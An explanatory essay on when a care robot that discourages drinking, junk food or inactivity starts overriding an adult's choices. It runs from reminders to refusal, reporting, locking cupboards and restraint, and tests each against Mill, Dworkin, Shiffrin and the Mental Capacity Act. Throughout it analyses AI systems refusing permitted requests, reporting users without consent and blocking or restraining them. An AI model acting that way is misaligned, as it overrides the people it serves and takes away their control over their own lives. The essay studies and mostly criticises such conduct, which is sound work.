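# When a Care Robot That Discourages Harmful Habits Oversteps Its Role

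## What can a care robot do about a harmful habit?

A care robot helps a person, at home or in an institution, with daily tasks, health routines or company. Some care robots lift, carry or feed, while others mostly talk. Either kind can end up with someone who drinks too much, eats badly, smokes or rarely leaves their chair, and its designers must decide how it should respond. It could only mention the risk, or it could argue, withhold its help or tell a nurse. Somewhere along that range, looking after a person's health becomes running their life. The central case is an adult who can make their own decisions and whose habit mainly harms themselves.

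### Emma, Jack and Marie

Emma and Jack are invented patients from Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). In it, the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, used them to poll the public.

Emma is 68 and an alcoholic. Age and poor health have left her unable to fetch things or cook for herself, so a care robot in her house does both. Her doctor advises her to quit drinking before her condition gets worse. She tells the robot to fetch her an alcoholic drink.

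Jack is 42 and severely obese. A recent stroke paralyzed his right side, and he needs daily care, especially with meals. His doctor has told him to eat a healthy diet to lower his risk of another stroke. He tells the robot to bring him junk food.

*Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports on focus groups in which older people and carers discussed a fictional 78-year-old called Marie. She has lived alone since her husband died ten years ago. She has leg ulcers, for which she needs to move about, and a nurse comes once a week to change the dressings. Her robot is a Care-O-bot, an existing service robot that the researchers were developing further. Several times a day it suggests that she walk with it to the window. She ignores it, because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling, but when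 the nurse asks, she says she is moving around more. She also sends the robot to the kitchen for bottled water, although the nurse would rather she went along and let it carry the drink back. She is grateful when it reminds her about her antibiotics. Its reminders to put her leg up on a stool irritate her, because she hardly ever forgets, and she sometimes takes the leg down on purpose so that the cat can sit on her lap.

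Emma and Jack ask for the thing that harms them, and they cannot get it without the robot. Marie asks for water, which is harmless. Her habit is harmful because of what she doesn't do, and she could walk to the kitchen herself, though with some discomfort.

### Nine possible interventions

In order of increasing interference, a robot could do the following.

1. Inform. The robot tells Jack what is in the meal he has ordered and how it fits the diet his doctor recommended.
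2. Remind. When Marie is back in her chair, the robot mentions the stool.
3. Suggest an alternative. It offers Jack a different meal that he also likes.
4. Persuade. It tells Marie why walking helps her ulcers and tries to bring her round to a short walk.
5. Repeat. Marie says no, and an hour later it asks again.
6. Refuse to help. Emma orders her drink and the robot does not bring it.
7. Report to an overseer, meaning the nurse, doctor or relative to whom the robot reports. The robot lets the nurse know that Marie has hardly left her chair all week.
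8. Block access. It locks the cupboard where Emma keeps her bottles.
9. Restrain. A visitor pours Emma a glass, and the robot takes hold of her arm as she reaches for it.

The order is approximate. Reporting leaves Marie just as free to sit still, but it takes away her control over what her nurse knows, and some people would mind that more than a refusal. Repeating starts out mild but may not be by the twentieth time. Some interventions do not fit the order at all. For example, the carers who discussed Marie also talked about a robot that switches off her television to get her walking, which blocks a harmless activity to pressure her into changing a different habit.

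The effect of refusal varies more than that of anything else on the list, because it depends on what the person can do without the robot. Marie can still get her own water if the robot won't fetch it, but Emma can't get her own drink, so refusing her has much the same effect as locking the cupboard. A rule that let robots refuse but never block would therefore protect Marie's freedom fairly well but Emma's hardly at all.

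Bedaf and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sharkey and Sharkey, warn that restraining people to keep them from harm could be a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics.

### Terms

Autonomy is a person's right and ability to make decisions about their own life. (Engineers use the word differently, for a robot's ability to operate unaided.) Decision-making capacity is the narrower ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when the person has to make it. Emma may have the capacity to decide about a drink at noon but lose it by evening after several drinks.

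Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Soft paternalism interferes only where the choice may not be informed or voluntary, as when a robot holds back Jack's order because he seems to have mistaken the item for the healthy version. Hard paternalism interferes even where the choice is informed and voluntary, as when the robot withholds the drink from a sober Emma who knows what it will do to her. If Emma had asked the robot to keep drink from her, its refusal would be harder to call paternalism. An override is an intervention that replaces the person's decision with the robot's or its programmer's.

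A nudge predictably changes behaviour by changing how options are presented, while leaving every option open and about as easy to take. A robot nudges Jack if it reads out the menu with the salads first. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning instead of informing it. If the robot told Marie that it would be heartbroken unless she came to the window, it would be exploiting her sympathy for feelings that it gives her no reason to believe in.

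Most arguments about such cases draw on two families of moral theory. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that duties owed to people require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking a duty would produce more good. Utilitarianism holds that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. A utilitarian would judge Emma's order by comparing how things will go with and without the drink, while a deontologist would ask what the robot's makers and carers owe her. The philosopher W. D. Ross added the idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Respecting Emma's decision and protecting her from harm can both be prima facie duties, but this does not settle which weighs more.

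### Talking companions and coaches

How much of the list a real robot can carry out depends first on whether it has arms. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, roughly divides care robots into physically assistive robots, which fetch, carry and lift, and socially assistive robots, which converse or connect people with one another. The two groups overlap.

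ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, belongs to the social group and has been on sale since 2022. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, beside a touch screen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, gives the price as a $250 initiation fee and a subscription from $40 a month. Unlike most smart speakers, which wait for a command, ElliQ can speak up when the user enters the room, suggest stretching exercises and remind them to take their medication. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old in New York State who has had one for about four years, likes it but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes another user, Dena Divelbiss, who has exercised more often, stayed hydrated and remembered her ten medications since she installed hers. Her account doesn't prove that the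 robot caused these changes, but it illustrates the habits the product targets. According to *ElliQ Expands Into Proactive Care With New AI Health Agent*, a later addition includes screenings, wellness routines and lifestyle recommendations.

Company policy determines how hard the robot ElliQ may push its users. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) prints the maker's code of ethics in full and comments on it. Two of the seven authors work for the company, one of them as its chief executive, so the paper is better evidence of what the company intends than of what happens in people's homes. The code refers to the robot's power to "proactively promote and drive human behavior change", always towards the user's wellbeing. When a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and starts promoting it only if the user agrees. But doctors and nurses whom the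 user has connected to the robot set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. The robot also limits how often it approaches the user in a day.

ElliQ can also notify a caregiver that the user is not feeling well, and the company sells a remote monitoring app. The Robot Report covered the app's launch in *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025). Under the code, data goes to other people only with the user's explicit permission, so Marie's nurse would hear about the missed walks only if Marie had agreed to share that.

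So a robot that anyone in the United States can order today can do everything on the list from informing to repeating, and it can also report. But none of the code's six principles mentions alcohol, tobacco or food. Under the code's introduction, the user's benefit is paramount and the user's wishes guide every interaction. Those two commitments agree when a user wants to stretch more, but they conflict in Emma's case, and the code has no rule for which takes priority.

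Other talking robots are still in trials. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and colleagues, describes a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot that the team trained for conversation and emotional support. Many participants worried that the robot would talk down to them. The team hopes later versions will do much more, including judging when to dispense medication that the patient has not asked for, but the pilot did not test this.

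### Machines that can fetch

A robot with an arm is already doing some of Marie's coaching in a real home. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a visit to Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, who is trying out a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in a University of New Hampshire pilot. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room and asks whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video. It also prompts him to eat lunch, drink water, take his medicine and wash. O'Brien calls this nudging in the everyday sense, but by the definition above these are reminders and suggestions. The robot's gripper can also pick up a water bottle and hold it out so that a person can drink through a straw.

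Hello Robot sells its Stretch 4 robot to researchers and developers for $29,950. The company has also piloted Stretch with people with severe mobility impairments, who steer it themselves through a phone app to fetch a drink or eat a meal. Emma could probably have her drink this way today. She would control the robot, and no software would check whether the drink was good for her.

Humanoid robots for the home are meant to take a spoken order instead, but they are much less dependable. The best-known one on offer is NEO, from the company 1X. In *NEO*, 1X promises early owners a robot that can do basic tasks by itself, with American deliveries from 2026. For complicated jobs, a company employee supervises it remotely. Fortune (2026) noted that in a newspaper's trial it did none of its tasks unaided. Notebookcheck reports that an earlier model, under remote control, took one minute and seven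 seconds to get a bottle of water out of a refrigerator and hand it to someone a few steps away. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the owner has to schedule each remote session and then give the employee access. If Emma's drink required such a session, a person in a headset would be moving the robot's hand, and any refusal would be that person's or the company's.

Results elsewhere are similar. In a Tokyo care home, a humanoid called D1 understood spoken commands and handed over objects, but it repeatedly failed to pour water from a jug and spilled it, according to HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1*. The American company Figure says that in September 2026 its robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* judges that rate too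 low for everyday chores, and none of those chores involved feeding or handling a person. Rivière and Denain (2026) caution in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a robot video may break down in ordinary use. A wheeled humanoid is in more settled use at a nursing home in Shenzhen, where it delivers necessities to residents' rooms, folds clothes and chats with residents as it works, according to Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?*. A machine like that one belongs to both groups of robots, since it could argue with Jack about his lunch and also bring it to him.

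### Refusing, blocking and restraining

A robot needs only software to refuse a request, and ElliQ already refuses to manage a user's financial data, even if the user asks. But a robot can meaningfully refuse to fetch something only if it is able to fetch it. Some apparent refusals are also just missing features. The first NEO owners will not be able to have it cook because, as 1X's *Neo Cooking with Nick* explains, the company wants it to gain experience with safer tasks before it handles anything sharp or hot. NEO would therefore not make Jack's fried dinner, for reasons unrelated to his health.

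The makers of ElliQ, Stretch and NEO do not present blocking or restraint as something their robots do for a user's health. Engineering is unlikely to be the obstacle to blocking. A talking robot with no arms could control an electronic lock on a drinks cupboard, and such a lock is far simpler than an arm that can open a refrigerator.

Restraint is different because it takes strength and close contact, though machines with both exist. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a showcase in Seoul with a robot that supports patients on the way to the bathroom, a portable feeding unit and a bed that shifts a sleeper's posture to prevent pressure sores. These machines are designed to help people move or eat. Holding back a resisting adult would require enough force to injure her, and makers are still trying to reduce that risk in ordinary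 use. Hello Robot's chief executive, whose company sells a competing lightweight robot, argues that full-size humanoids can become dangerous whenever a system fails.

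## When does discouragement become an override?

The nine interventions are ordered roughly from mild to severe, but the order does not show where the robot stops advising and starts deciding for the person. Philosophers have proposed several tests for that point, though with states, doctors and friends in mind rather than machines. The tests give the most conflicting results when the robot refuses to help.

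### Interference, consent and motive

Gerald Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that one party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, if three conditions hold.

1. The act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or in some other way promote their interests, values or good.

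When a robot withholds Emma's drink on her doctor's advice, it acts without her consent and for her sake, so whether the refusal is paternalistic depends almost entirely on whether it counts as interference. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threats of physical force, lies, withholding information that the person has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty. By this standard, a robot can tell Jack what is in his burger, remind Marie about the stool and argue with both of them without acting paternalistically, provided that what it says is true. It would be interfering if it told Jack falsely that the burgers had run out, or if it made eating a proper meal a condition of bringing Emma's drink.

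Under the motive condition, a refusal is paternalistic only if it is meant for the user's own good. Suppose the maker stops the robot from fetching alcohol because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The maker hasn't treated Emma paternalistically, but it has still overridden her, because its decision has replaced hers. A maker therefore cannot defend a refusal just by showing that it wasn't paternalistic.

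The consent condition covers people who do not know what is being done. If the robot tells the nurse about Marie's missed walks without Marie's knowledge, she has not consented, even though she has not objected. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a looser version, in which acting with indifference to the person's values or preferences is enough. If nobody programmed the robot to consider Marie's fear of falling, it might meet this version even though nobody meant to overrule her.

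### The harm principle and the unsafe bridge

Dworkin's definition leaves open when paternalism is wrong. John Stuart Mill gave a strict answer in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, only preventing harm to others can justify using power over an adult against their will. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant".

Mill thought that when someone acts foolishly, others have good reason to argue with him, persuade him and even beg him, but not to force him or make him suffer for choosing otherwise. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, the acceptable responses he lists are advice, instruction, persuasion and, if necessary, avoidance. On the list of interventions, he would draw the line somewhere after persuasion.

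Two of his reasons apply especially to robots. The first is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The second is that outsiders who overrule them have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, or may be right in general and wrong for this person. A health rule in a robot's software is such a presumption. A rule that people with leg ulcers should keep the leg up may be sound medicine, but whoever wrote it did not know about Marie's cat.

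Mill argues that when someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, others may go beyond persuasion and turn him back by force. This does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall in the water. If the harm is possible but not certain, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to use their judgement fully.

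By the reasoning in the bridge example, if someone has stored cleaning fluid in Emma's gin bottle and the robot has no time to tell her, it may knock the glass away. The example does not justify anyone stopping her from drinking whisky while she is sober, because another glass might not harm her, her doctor has already warned her about the risk, and she wants the drink. After several glasses, whether anyone may stop her depends on her decision-making capacity at that moment.

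### Checking a choice and overruling it

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, a position close to the one behind the bridge example. As Dworkin summarises it, others may step in when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, to inform them or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect whatever voluntary choice the person then makes. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the condition for stepping in as a choice that the person did not make "in a substantially voluntary way". A hard paternalist would sometimes hold back even a walker who knows all about the bridge and wants to cross.

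Soft paternalism limits how long a robot may interfere rather than which interventions on the list it may use. If Jack may have mistaken the fried chicken for the grilled, the robot can hold his order long enough to ask. Once he says he wants it fried, the robot has to bring it. Refusing for ten seconds can be acceptable when refusing all day is not, and the same applies to locking a cupboard.

How much soft paternalism permits depends on how voluntary a choice has to be. If a craving is enough to make Emma's order involuntary, a soft paternalist could keep alcohol from her indefinitely and still claim to respect all her voluntary choices. Pope, in a study of hard paternalism, argues that Feinberg himself broadened soft paternalism until it justified restrictions that were really hard paternalism. A robot's maker would be tempted to do the same, because claiming to step in only when a choice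 is involuntary sounds much better than admitting to overruling customers.

The kind of mistake a person is making also matters. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes with ends that seem mistaken. If Marie sits all day because she believes rest heals ulcers, she is wrong about a fact, and a weak paternalist could interfere to serve her own goal. But she may know that walking would help and still prefer comfort and the cat. In that case she is ranking things she values, and the robot has no factual mistake to correct.

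### Substituting one judgement for another

In 2000, Seana Shiffrin shifted attention from the affected person's freedom to the paternalist's reasons. On her account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their judgement for someone else's, on a matter that person rightly controls, because they think theirs is better. This need not restrict the other person's liberty, and even failing to do something can be paternalistic.

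Suppose Emma asks a neighbour who is going to the shop to bring back whisky. If he refuses because he trusts his own view of her drinking over hers, he acts paternalistically on Shiffrin's account, even though she can phone the shop herself. Refusing because his bag is already full would not be paternalistic.

A robot has no view of Emma's judgement, so the account needs adjusting. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) accept that robots cannot form the intentions behind human paternalism. They use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" instead, and assess the robot's behaviour as the result of a human-led design process. The question is then whether the designers, or the doctor who set Emma's limits, withheld the drink because they trusted their own judgement over hers.

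Fox (2019) objects to accounts that define paternalism by a negative judgement about the other person. He argues that their defenders end up abandoning the familiar idea that paternalism is for the recipient's good. Eventually, he says, they also stop asking what the paternalist really thinks and ask what it would be reasonable to suppose he thought. That last change looks like a retreat when the paternalist is a person, but it is hard to avoid with a robot. A refusal may come from a company policy, a doctor's setting and the software's training all at once, and Emma has only the robot's behaviour to go on.

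### The tests along the list

The table applies the four tests to a sober adult who knows the risk, has not agreed to the intervention and endangers nobody else. "Yes" means the intervention is an override.

| Intervention | Interference condition | Harm principle | Soft paternalism | Substituted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform, remind, suggest | No | No | No | No |
| Persuade with honest reasons | No | No | No | No |
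| Repeat | Once it burdens the choice | Once it works as a penalty | Once the choice is clear and the repetition burdens it | If it treats a settled answer as a mistake |
| Refuse | If the person has no other way | If the person has no other way | Beyond a brief check, if there is no other way | If the reason is distrust of the person's judgement |
| Report | If autonomy includes control of one's information | Only if compulsion follows | If it continues after a clear no | Yes |
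| Block | Yes | Yes | Beyond a brief check | Yes |
| Restrain | Yes | Yes | Beyond a brief check | Yes |

The verdict on reporting is the least settled of these, because reporting leaves the habit alone. A nurse who learns about the missed walks can still only talk to Marie about them, so Mill would have little to object to unless the nurse then forced Marie to change. On Shiffrin's account, however, Marie is entitled to decide what the nurse knows about her day, and she has chosen to tell the nurse that she is moving around more.

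Ghosh and colleagues discuss a similar case. After a stroke, a woman they call María lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. Ghosh and colleagues count every alert the robot sends without her consent as paternalistic. This seems right, even though the alerts don't stop her from doing anything and may never change how she lives, because the robot overrides her decision about who should know about her health.

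### Help that nobody asked for

All four tests allow the mildest interventions, but some disability scholars would not. Ghosh and colleagues, who draw on critical disability studies, define ableist paternalism as well-meant treatment based on the mistaken assumption that people need to be helped, saved or tutored just because they are disabled. Unwanted help can count as ableist paternalism, as can infantilising people or dismissing their decisions.

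Under their definition, robot-mediated paternalism occurs whenever a robot takes part in something intended to benefit a user who either does not know the aim or does not want it. The definition does not require any interference. One of their examples is a robot that suggests healthy recipes. By this definition, Jack's robot could go wrong on the third step of the list, before it had refused him anything.

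Dworkin complains that advocates of nudging define paternalism so broadly that one could replace the word with "benevolence" and lose nothing important. His complaint would apply here too. If a suggestion that Jack can ignore counts as paternalism, the word no longer identifies a loss of freedom, and we need another word for what is wrong with locking his fridge.

Even so, the charge points to a decision that the four tests don't cover, because they start from the robot's first intervention. Someone had already decided that the robot should comment on Jack's meals. Many people aged 42 eat badly without a machine commenting on it, and those who buy a diet app choose to. Jack has a robot because he needs help getting food to his mouth. If its makers use that need as an opportunity to coach him on what to eat, they are treating his paralysis as if it cast doubt on his judgement. A designer could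 check for this by asking whether they would add the same coaching, unrequested, to a product for people who can cook for themselves.

The paper is a short workshop contribution with no data, so it cannot show how often this happens. Its authors accept that good care can involve an override, for example when a person with dementia is in danger.

### How many reminders are too many?

Mill put no limit on how much others may advise or urge a person, even when he doesn't want to hear it, as long as he makes the final decision. But Marie's robot stays in her home, so it can keep pressing advice on her after a neighbour would have left.

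A reminder is useful if the person may have forgotten, or if something has changed since they last decided. Each reminder about Marie's antibiotics concerns a new dose. But once she has heard the reminder to use the stool and kept her leg down, another one gives her no new information and only makes her refuse again. If the robot stops reminding her only when she complies, its reminders act as a mild penalty for keeping her leg down.

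In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, and that it penalizes people who can afford it for having a particular taste. Reminders can act like such a tax. They irritate Marie, and someone with less patience might give in to make them stop, even if the robot hadn't convinced them.

None of these philosophers says how many reminders are too many, and a count would be a poor measure anyway. Twenty reminders about twenty doses of medicine may burden nobody, whereas three in an hour about the same walk probably do. Better measures are what the latest reminder adds to the previous one and how much effort the person needs to end the subject. ElliQ's daily limit on approaches caps the total, but a robot could obey such a limit and still use every approach to urge a walk that the user had already declined.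 If saying "not today" is enough to drop the matter until tomorrow, the decision remains the user's and takes little effort to enforce.

For some people, even the first warning is out of place. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey consider someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home and opens a drawer full of sharp knives. They think even mentioning the danger could be inappropriate and irritating, depending on how advanced the dementia is.

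### Refusal when the robot is the only means

Emma can phone the shop or ask someone else if a neighbour won't buy her whisky, but she may have no way to get it if her robot declines.

One can still argue that the robot is only declining to help, since the freedom to drink does not include a right to have somebody bring the drink. Mill thought that people may avoid someone whose habits they dislike, and may prefer others when they hand out "optional good offices", meaning favours they do not owe. In a similar example from Dworkin, a father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to another, with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Similarly, Emma could not fetch whisky before the robot came, so if it brings her soup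 but no whisky, she eats better than before and is no worse off.

The permission to withhold favours does not transfer easily to a machine, though. Mill justified it as an exercise of the refuser's own individuality. The neighbour has a life of his own, and perhaps a conscience that objects to supplying an alcoholic, but a robot has neither. A remote operator steering the robot could claim the neighbour's freedom to say no. But code that refuses every order for alcohol does not spare anyone in the room from acting against their principles. Mill also held that people should not withhold favours that tend to a person's improvement. So even on his terms, Jack's robot could not withhold help with his stroke exercises because of what he ate for lunch.

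The opposing argument is that when a person depends on a robot, its refusal to help controls them. Dworkin's definition covers omissions, so a robot can interfere by doing nothing. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill counts measures that make a commodity "impossible or difficult" to obtain as infringements of the buyer's liberty. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison because this would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He adds that every increase in cost is a prohibition to those who cannot pay it.

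Mill was writing about laws and money, but the effort required to get something can also restrict a person's choices. If Marie's robot won't bring her water, she can still get it by making an uncomfortable walk, whereas Emma cannot get whisky herself. Even Mill's case for leaving sellers free, which rests on providing cheap and good products rather than on liberty, assumes that buyers can supply themselves elsewhere, which Emma cannot do.

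Ghosh and colleagues point out that a robotic wheelchair can easily override the wishes of someone who depends on it to move. If it refused to enter a pub, most people would say it had kept its user out rather than declined to assist. *Granny and the robots* (2012), also by Sharkey and Sharkey, suggests that assistive technology under an older person's control could become an extension of their body and mind. If Emma's robot does the work of her arms and legs, its refusal to help her get a drink is like losing the use of her limbs whenever she wants one.

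When a person depends on a robot, its refusal takes an option away from them, but dependence alone does not entitle them to every service. The same paper raises the question of whether a robot should throw an older person off a balcony at their request. That person might depend on the robot as completely as Emma does. Whether anyone is entitled to take the option away is a separate question, and it is much easier to answer for the balcony request than for a request for a glass of whisky.

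The choice between the two arguments depends largely on whether Emma has another practical way to get the drink. Being able to phone a shop is not enough, because someone still has to answer the door, open the bottle and put a glass within her reach. If the robot won't do any of that, the delivery is useless to her. But if a home help comes every afternoon and is willing to pour her a drink, the robot's refusal only delays it by a few hours and resembles the neighbour's refusal.

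It also depends on what the robot is compared with. The claim that Emma is no worse off assumes that she would have had no help without the robot. But if the robot replaced a carer who used to bring her an evening drink, she lost that help when it arrived. She also has a better claim to the robot's services than the child had to the inheritance, because the robot is there to fetch things for her. What she agreed to when it was installed could narrow that claim.

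On Shiffrin's account, if the designers programmed the refusal because they distrust Emma's judgement, they have acted paternalistically even if the home help pours the whisky an hour later. This describes the designers' attitude fairly but is a poor guide to how serious the refusal is. A refusal that Emma can get round affects her life far less than one she can't, even when the designers' motives are the same. Where she depends on the robot completely, its refusal determines what she drinks, and it is an override even if the makers describe it as declining to take part.

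Complicity is still a reason to refuse. The robot would contribute to the harm by handing Emma the glass, but not by leaving a cupboard unlocked. A neighbour can reasonably refuse to pour. People who control the only help available to her have a weaker case, because their refusal also makes the decision for her.

### Restraint and the slippery slope

All four tests rule out blocking and restraining once it is clear that the person has understood the risk and made a choice. People still disagree about whether robots that use force in a few obvious emergencies would end up using it much more widely.

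Sharkey and Sharkey start with cases in which it is hard to object to a robot using force. It could stop an older woman from walking into heavy traffic, take matches out of someone's hand, or get between them and a hot stove. But then everyone has to trust the robot to classify what is dangerous. They also imagine a robot taking doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity, and a bottle of alcohol from an older woman in case she gets drunk and falls. Because of such cases they warn, like Bedaf and colleagues, of a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics.

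Prescott (2013) writes in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?* that slippery-slope arguments are valid only if their proponents can show a clear causal chain from the harmless beginning to the terrible end. The whole chain may be unlikely even when each link is likely. For example, if each tree that falls in a forest has a 90% chance of knocking down one neighbour, an average of only ten trees fall, and the chance that a fiftieth falls is below 1%. Prescott also tells critics to look for "defeaters", meaning anything that could interrupt the chain.

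He responds to fears that robots will isolate older people and psychologically damage children. He does not discuss restraint, but two of his defeaters apply to it. The first, which he takes from Bryson's work on robot nannies, is the fear of expensive legal liability. A company could expect legal action if its robot bruised a woman's arm while keeping her from a glass of sherry. The second is the political influence of older voters, who would presumably object to machines that hold them down. The makers of ElliQ, Stretch and NEO do not offer restraint as a health feature, so there is little sign that the chain has started.

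Prescott's reply is weaker against blocking, where the causal chain is short. Electronic locks already exist, and a worried family could easily want one on the drinks cupboard. A single software update could introduce blocking to every robot of the same model, so it would not have to spread from house to house. Prescott himself recommends safeguards wherever the causal chain is convincing.

Part of the warning also does not depend on prediction. If preventing harm is a good enough reason to take away the matches, it seems to be a good enough reason to take away the bottle, and no estimate of probabilities can separate the two. Mill's bridge example distinguishes them because the woman who hasn't seen the traffic does not want to be hit by it, while Emma does want her drink. A rule that allowed force only against dangers the person is unaware of would not expand to cover whisky, however many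 items someone added to the list.

A robot would still have to tell the two situations apart. Sharkey and Sharkey thought robots were good at following well-specified rules but bad at understanding social context or predicting what people intend. More than a decade later, machines are much better at interpreting speech and images, but Sharkey and Sharkey's legal objection does not depend on how well a robot perceives. Carers can already restrict someone's liberty to protect them, but there are legal procedures for making that decision. A robot that keeps an older person out of parts of her own home could amount to imprisonment without trial, because nobody would have had to justify the restriction beforehand.

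## Does it matter whether the person can decide, or agreed beforehand?

The four tests assumed a sober adult who knows the risk and has not agreed to the intervention. But Emma may be too drunk to understand what the robot tells her, or she may have told it in the morning to ignore whatever she says that night.

### One decision at one time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out when someone may decide for another person who cannot. It starts from five principles.

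1. Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.
4. Anything done for someone who lacks capacity must be in their best interests.
5. Before acting, the carer must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

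A person lacks capacity if, when the decision has to be made, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make it. They are unable to make it if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. Failing at any one of the four is enough.

The bar for being able to decide is fairly low. A person only has to understand an explanation in simple language and remember it for a short time. Jack has to understand that fried food makes another stroke more likely, but he does not have to understand how.

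The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so Emma may be able to decide about whisky but not about selling her house. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guidance notes that alcohol can temporarily take away the ability to decide.

If Emma lacks capacity at ten in the evening, her carers must act in her best interests, which include more than her health. They must consider whether and when she will regain capacity, involve her as far as they can, and take account of her past and present wishes, beliefs and values. Since she will probably be sober by morning, the whisky can usually wait until then, but this would not justify stopping her drinks for good. Refusing her a drink is not always safe either, because sudden withdrawal can cause seizures in someone who is physically dependent on alcohol.

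The Act adds two conditions for restraint, meaning force, the threat of force or a restriction on movement. The carer must reasonably believe restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Locking the drinks cupboard would probably not count as restraint, but it would still have to be in Emma's best interests.

### What a robot can observe

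A robot could be good at helping people decide. It can explain a risk in plain words as often as Jack likes, show him pictures, and wait until he is rested. It can also collect evidence about capacity, such as how many drinks it has poured Emma since lunch, whether she is slurring, and whether she can repeat what her doctor told her.

But this evidence is easy to misread, because Jack may struggle to speak while understanding everything. His stroke paralyzed his right side, so it probably damaged the left half of his brain, which handles language in most people. Under the Act, nobody may conclude that he lacks capacity merely from a condition or behaviour that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions about him.

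A person's ability to weigh the risks is even harder to observe. One person may recite the dangers of drinking without being able to apply them to the glass in front of her, while another may say "I know, bring it anyway" because she has thought about it for thirty years.

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), Sorell and Draper wrote that a robot would not normally be able to tell whether a request was competent and autonomous. They gave this as their reason for programming a robot not to drop someone off a balcony on request. Robots can now hold a far better conversation, so a robot could ask Emma sensible follow-up questions. It would still make mistakes, and most of them could affect people who are able to decide.

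Suppose Emma orders 1,000 drinks and lacks the capacity to decide for 50 of them, and that the robot's software judges her state correctly 90% of the time. The robot would rightly stop 45 orders and wrongly stop 95, so about two thirds of its refusals would override her when she was able to decide. At 99% accuracy, the share would still be about one in six.

The law also leaves a gap. The Act protects a carer from liability if they took reasonable steps to find out whether the person had capacity and reasonably believed that the person lacked it. A designer who wrote a rule last year has no belief about Emma's state tonight, and it is doubtful whether software can hold a belief in the sense the law requires. So a robot that suspects Emma cannot decide has good reason to pause and bring in a human who can talk to her, but much less reason to settle the question itself.

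### Does craving take away the ability to decide?

Drunkenness is the easier case, because it passes and most people accept that someone who is drunk enough lacks the capacity to decide. But Emma may be sober and still crave a drink so badly that it is unclear whether she is choosing at all. If she isn't, even a soft paternalist might refuse her the drink.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a desire. Emma's desire for whisky is a first-order desire, and a wish to be rid of it would be a second-order desire. He used "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

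Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to resist it. He sides with his desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if the craving faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back.

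A robot that refuses Emma whisky supports the desire she sides with if she is an unwilling addict, but opposes it if she is a willing one. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, defends Frankfurt's view that only the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug. On this account, both addicts lack control, but only the willing addict's act expresses her self. So even proof that Emma could not control her drinking would not show whether a refusal serves her will or thwarts it.

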